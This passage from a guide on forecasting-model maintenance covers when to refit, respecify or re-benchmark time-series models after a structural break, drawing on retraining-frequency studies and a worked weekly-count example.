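An announcement matters because it raises p. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the probability of a break was 89% after the second error if a change had been announced and 9% if it had not. By then the forecaster has one usable error, because she leaves out the unusually large first one. She should therefore update if a change was announced and wait if it was not.

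Refitting on her usual 104 weeks would help much less than the table suggests. Ten weeks after the change, the refitted model's mean squared error would still be roughly 190, an excess of 90, which is almost as bad as the result of a correction based on a single error.

The rule also accounts for only one decision ahead. Waiting another week adds an observation, which improves both the estimate of p and the update. Katz notes that a full treatment would include the value of waiting and could move the threshold.

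### What studies of schedules show

Most of the evidence on schedules comes from large collections of business data, and it suggests that frequent refitting adds little. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models, five of them neural networks, on 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Each model was trained on all the series in a collection together. Zanotti compared ten refitting intervals for each collection, from 7 to 364 days for the daily data and from 1 to 52 weeks for the weekly data, over a year of forecasts.

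For nearly all the models, accuracy barely depended on how often Zanotti refitted them. Even without any refitting, accuracy fell by less than 5%, and on the weekly data, refitting less often slightly improved it. Forecasts of the whole distribution lost slightly more accuracy, up to 5–6%. Refitting monthly instead of weekly reduced computing time by about 75% in many cases.

Frequent refitting also makes the forecast for a given date change more from one forecast origin to the next, which makes planning harder. Zanotti (2025) measured these changes in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, using data that included 2,557 daily series from finance, industry and other fields. Forecasts generally became steadier as refits became rarer. Zanotti recommends refitting about every 21 to 30 days for daily data and at intervals of up to eight weeks for weekly data.

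The results were different for models fitted to one series at a time, like the office's autoregression. On the Walmart data, exponential smoothing steadily lost accuracy as refits became rarer, although its forecasts also became more stable.

Neither study tests what happens after a marked break. Zanotti attributes the retail results to stable demand, without concept drift, in both collections and lists this as a limitation. Some individual products may have had breaks, but an average over thousands of series would hide them. The findings therefore show that an old model loses little accuracy while the process stays the same, as the cost rule predicts, since p and B are then both small. They give no guidance on how long to wait after a rule change. Zanotti also kept the models' settings fixed, so the studies contain no evidence about retuning.

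*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* covers both situations. On 47,982 monthly series, choosing the model's form every eight months instead of every month raised the error by only 0.06%, and never choosing it again raised the error by 0.87%. Katz refitted the parameters every month in all these cases. He then simulated series with a permanent level shift of 30%, the same proportion as the office's jump. Choosing the form every month was the best policy there, and no alarm setting beat it. When he added outliers instead, a new form chosen from the data was often a bad one. The best policies rarely changed the form, and their errors were 8–11% lower than with monthly updates of the form.

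The best frequency therefore depends on whether a break has occurred and whether it will last. An announcement gives the forecaster some of this information. For example, a new reporting rule is meant to last, so she has less reason to fear that she is reacting to an outlier.

### Alarms and schedules on changing data

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) uses changing data from the bank ING to compare monthly model updates with updates made only after an alarm. The data are 16 series of processor and memory use from eight of the bank's machines, covering about nine months of 2023. ING forecasts each series two weeks ahead with a tree-based model, which it refits and retunes every month. The alarm monitored properties of the data such as variance and autocorrelation, not forecast errors.

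The alarm policy needed 50–67% fewer updates than the schedule. Its error was lower on seven series, equal on one and higher on eight. Most of the differences were small, but on the two series from Machine 3 its error was 5.7% and 19.2% higher. On average, the alarm policy was about 0.8% less accurate than the schedule, but about 0.9% more accurate when Machine 3 is excluded.

Machine 3 had short, sudden changes. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues think the alarm missed some of them because it stops working after each detection until it has collected enough new data to compare with. They also think the first update came too early, with too little data from after the change for the model to learn the new pattern. The cost rule's unstated assumption fails in the same way. The researchers recommend updating on a schedule for series like these and using alarms for the others. With only 16 series from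 one company, the study can't show how common such machines are.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled updates with updates triggered by two alarms in 3,933 simulated runs. The models sorted cases into two categories instead of forecasting a number, and each policy could update at most 5, 10 or 20 times. When models stayed frozen between updates, the schedule beat both alarms after abrupt and gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on artificial data. One alarm used most of its updates on noise before the change. The other missed gradual changes and left many of its updates unused. Alarms did better only when the process kept switching between two states.

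Dasari also shows that slow deployment weakens a schedule. If a schedule has 20 updates over 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps. When training and deployment take 520 steps, each update is still under way when the next is due, so only about half of them happen. When the model instead learned a little from every new observation, no policy beat never updating by more than a small margin in any of 54 comparisons. This was a simple linear model that learned each outcome immediately, but the result supports small, continuous corrections, such as adding recent errors back to the forecast.

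In the simulation in Katz's paper on learning debt, alarms did better than schedules. A regression model forecast for 200 periods while its coefficient or the noise changed, and Katz added up the cost of updates and of worse forecasts. One policy updated the model when the distance between it and a copy updated every period was large. On average, this policy's total cost was 32% lower than that of the best schedule and 2.5% lower than that of a CUSUM alarm. When the cost of an update was very low, the CUSUM's total cost was about 5% lower than this policy's. The two policies that applied the cost rule most directly, by comparing the estimated loss from waiting with the cost of an update, had a total cost about 15% higher than the CUSUM's.

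The cost rule seems more useful for choosing an alarm's threshold than for replacing the alarm, because p and B are hard to estimate from recent data. Schedules may have done better in Dasari's runs partly because false alarms did so much harm under the fixed budgets. Katz's model also had exactly the right form, which few real models have.

*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2026) compared policies for deciding when to update three neural networks on eight common benchmarks. No simple policy was best for all three networks, and the policies based on costs or predicted performance did not consistently beat a schedule or a basic alarm. For the simplest network on weather data, a cost-based policy updated twice and had an error of 0.201, compared with 0.191 for never updating and 0.183 for a schedule with 18 updates.

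The paper's own policy did best on average. It trains a small model to predict when errors are about to rise. But a predicted rise in errors doesn't mean that updating will help, since no update can reduce errors that come from more variable shocks.

### When refitting is the wrong remedy

Refitting more often doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Katz's *How we knew COVID was over* describes an Airbnb forecasting model that learned a change in the timing of cancellations during the pandemic. Customers later went back to their old habits, but the pandemic assumption remained in the model's structure. Every routine refit looked normal, but the forecasts kept missing in the same direction until someone investigated and removed the assumption.

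Katz's team now leaves the model alone if an error is within the model's normal range. They refit the model if the process still has the form it assumes but the parameters have drifted, and respecify it if the errors keep the same sign after refits.

The office's forecaster would see the same warning. Ten weeks after the rule change, her refitted autoregression still forecasts about 9 too low on average, because it uses a single average for the periods before and after the change. She has to respecify it by adding the step variable.

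Airbnb also refitted a model too soon, ahead of its scheduled date, after a large event brought many bookings forward in one market. The model treated the unusual quarter as the new level, and its next two forecasts were too high. After the pandemic, refitting failed because the model shared information between markets that no longer moved together. Its error was about three times its pre-pandemic level, and changing which markets shared information cut that error by a little over half. These are one company's accounts, with no published data, so they show how updates can fail but not how often.

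The paper on learning debt adds the case of Airbnb, where a payment-policy change on 26 January 2024 shifted bookings closer to the dates that the company forecasts. Katz's monitoring policy called for an update on 8 March, 16 weeks before the next half-yearly refit on 28 June. He assigns a penalty of 1/3 for each week with a stale model and 2/3 for each unnecessary refit, which gives totals of 9.33 for the half-yearly schedule and 3.33 for the monitoring policy. This assumes that the March refit, with only six weeks of new data, removed the whole error. If it removed half, the monitoring policy's total would be 6.0, still lower than the schedule's but by a much smaller margin.

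### When to compare with baselines again

An alarm that monitors the model's errors can't show that a baseline has become better than the model, so some events call for a new comparison of the two even when no alarm has gone off.

The clearest reason to reassess a model is a change in what it has to forecast. When the CDC switched its influenza forecasting challenge from outpatient visits to hospital admissions, a model's skill at forecasting visits was not evidence of its skill at forecasting admissions.

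A baseline can also improve while the model stays the same, as the IFS did in May 2026. Suppose the office used to publish each count a week late, so a forecast for next week had to look two weeks ahead, but now publishes on time. The no-change forecast's mean squared error falls from 200 to 133. If the forecaster's software still reads the old, late file, her model's error stays at 125, so no alarm goes off, but her skill relative to the no-change forecast falls from 0.375 to 0.06. She could gain far more by reading the new file than by refitting.

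Switching the series used to score forecasts, such as from first figures to final ones, can trigger a false alarm. The forecaster should rescore the model and the baselines on the new series, including past weeks if possible, and not average the old scores with the new ones.

She also needs a new comparison whenever she refits the model. The old version's errors don't show how accurate the new version is, and refitting can make a model worse, as it did at Airbnb and with the rainfall model that researchers trained further on American analyses. She should compare the new version, the old version and a no-change forecast on the same weeks, none of which either version saw in fitting. The alarm's threshold came from the old version, so she also needs a new record of normal errors to reset it.

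### The weekly count, step by step

After the rule change, the forecaster can order her options by how much new data they need. The no-change forecast requires no estimates, a level correction requires one, a refit requires several, and retuning needs the most data.

| New counts so far | Forecast to use | Evidence that justifies the step | Mean squared error one week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old model, converted to the new rule if there was an overlap period | Size of the jump in the overlap data | About 1,000 without an overlap, 102 with a good one |
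| 1 to 4 | No-change | Probability of the jump above 15% | 133 |
| 5 to about 20 | Old model plus its average error since the second week | Average error clearly different from zero, and steady | 125, falling to 105 |
| From about 20 | Refitted model with a step variable | Lower error than no-change over ten weeks side by side | 105, falling to 102 |
| 200 or more | Retuned model | Better accuracy on data from the new rule | Depends on the settings |

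If she can estimate the new average to within about three reports from an overlap period, she can correct the level on the announced date and skip the no-change stage. Otherwise, she switches to the no-change forecast as soon as she has the first new count, which requires no setup. Compared with keeping the old model, switching raises her mean squared error by 33 if the average has not moved and lowers it by 192 if the average has jumped by 30. Switching therefore lowers her expected squared error when the probability of a jump exceeds 33 ÷ (33 + 192), or about 15%. With the announcement and a first error of 21, the probability was 72%. Without an announcement, it would not pass 15% until the third error.

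The level correction is as accurate as the no-change forecast when it averages three usable errors and more accurate with four, which she has after the fifth week. The average of those four errors is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 9.8 reports from zero, which happens about 85% of the time when the true average is 15. She should also check whether the errors are shrinking towards zero, which would suggest a temporary jump, or growing, which would suggest a new trend. If the result is unclear, she can keep using the no-change forecast for a few more weeks, which raises her mean squared error by at most 33.

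Refitting isn't worth its cost if she needs only one-week forecasts. After ten weeks, the corrected old model forecasts one week ahead almost as accurately as a refitted model with a step variable. At the earlier rate of $500 a day for an excess of 225, the total future gain from refitting is at most about $600, less than its $1,000 cost. She should refit if she also needs forecasts further ahead, because each horizon needs its own correction, and the first eight-week error that comes entirely from the new rule isn't available until the ninth week. A refitted model provides the right level for every horizon at once.

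She also needs to refit if the carry-over coefficient has changed. She can check by plotting the corrected errors against the previous week's count. If the points show no slope, the coefficient is probably still 0.5. After ten weeks the slope has a standard error of about 0.27, so she would notice only a very large change. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would take more than a year to detect reliably. Until then, the old weeks are better evidence about the coefficient than the new ones.

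Before she relies on the refitted model, she should compare it with the no-change forecast for about ten weeks. A significant difference would take about 58 weeks to appear, even if the model had exactly the right parameters. She can accept weaker evidence because years of data under the old rule already show that the carry-over helps. Over ten weeks, a model with the right parameters has a lower error than no-change about 88% of the time, and a model as poor as the frozen one does about 3% of the time. If the refitted model has the higher error, she should keep the corrected old model or no-change and repeat the comparison later.

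Retuning comes last because it needs so much data. In the earlier smoothing example, telling two nearby settings apart took about 200 observations, almost four years of weekly data. By then she may not need to retune. After 104 weeks her usual window contains only new counts, and if the shocks and the carry-over have not changed, the old window length suits the new process as well as it suited the old one. She has a reason to retune earlier if the refitted model's errors average zero but stay clearly larger than before and its skill falls. She can then get more validation data by converting old counts to the new rule, if the overlap period has given her a reliable ratio.
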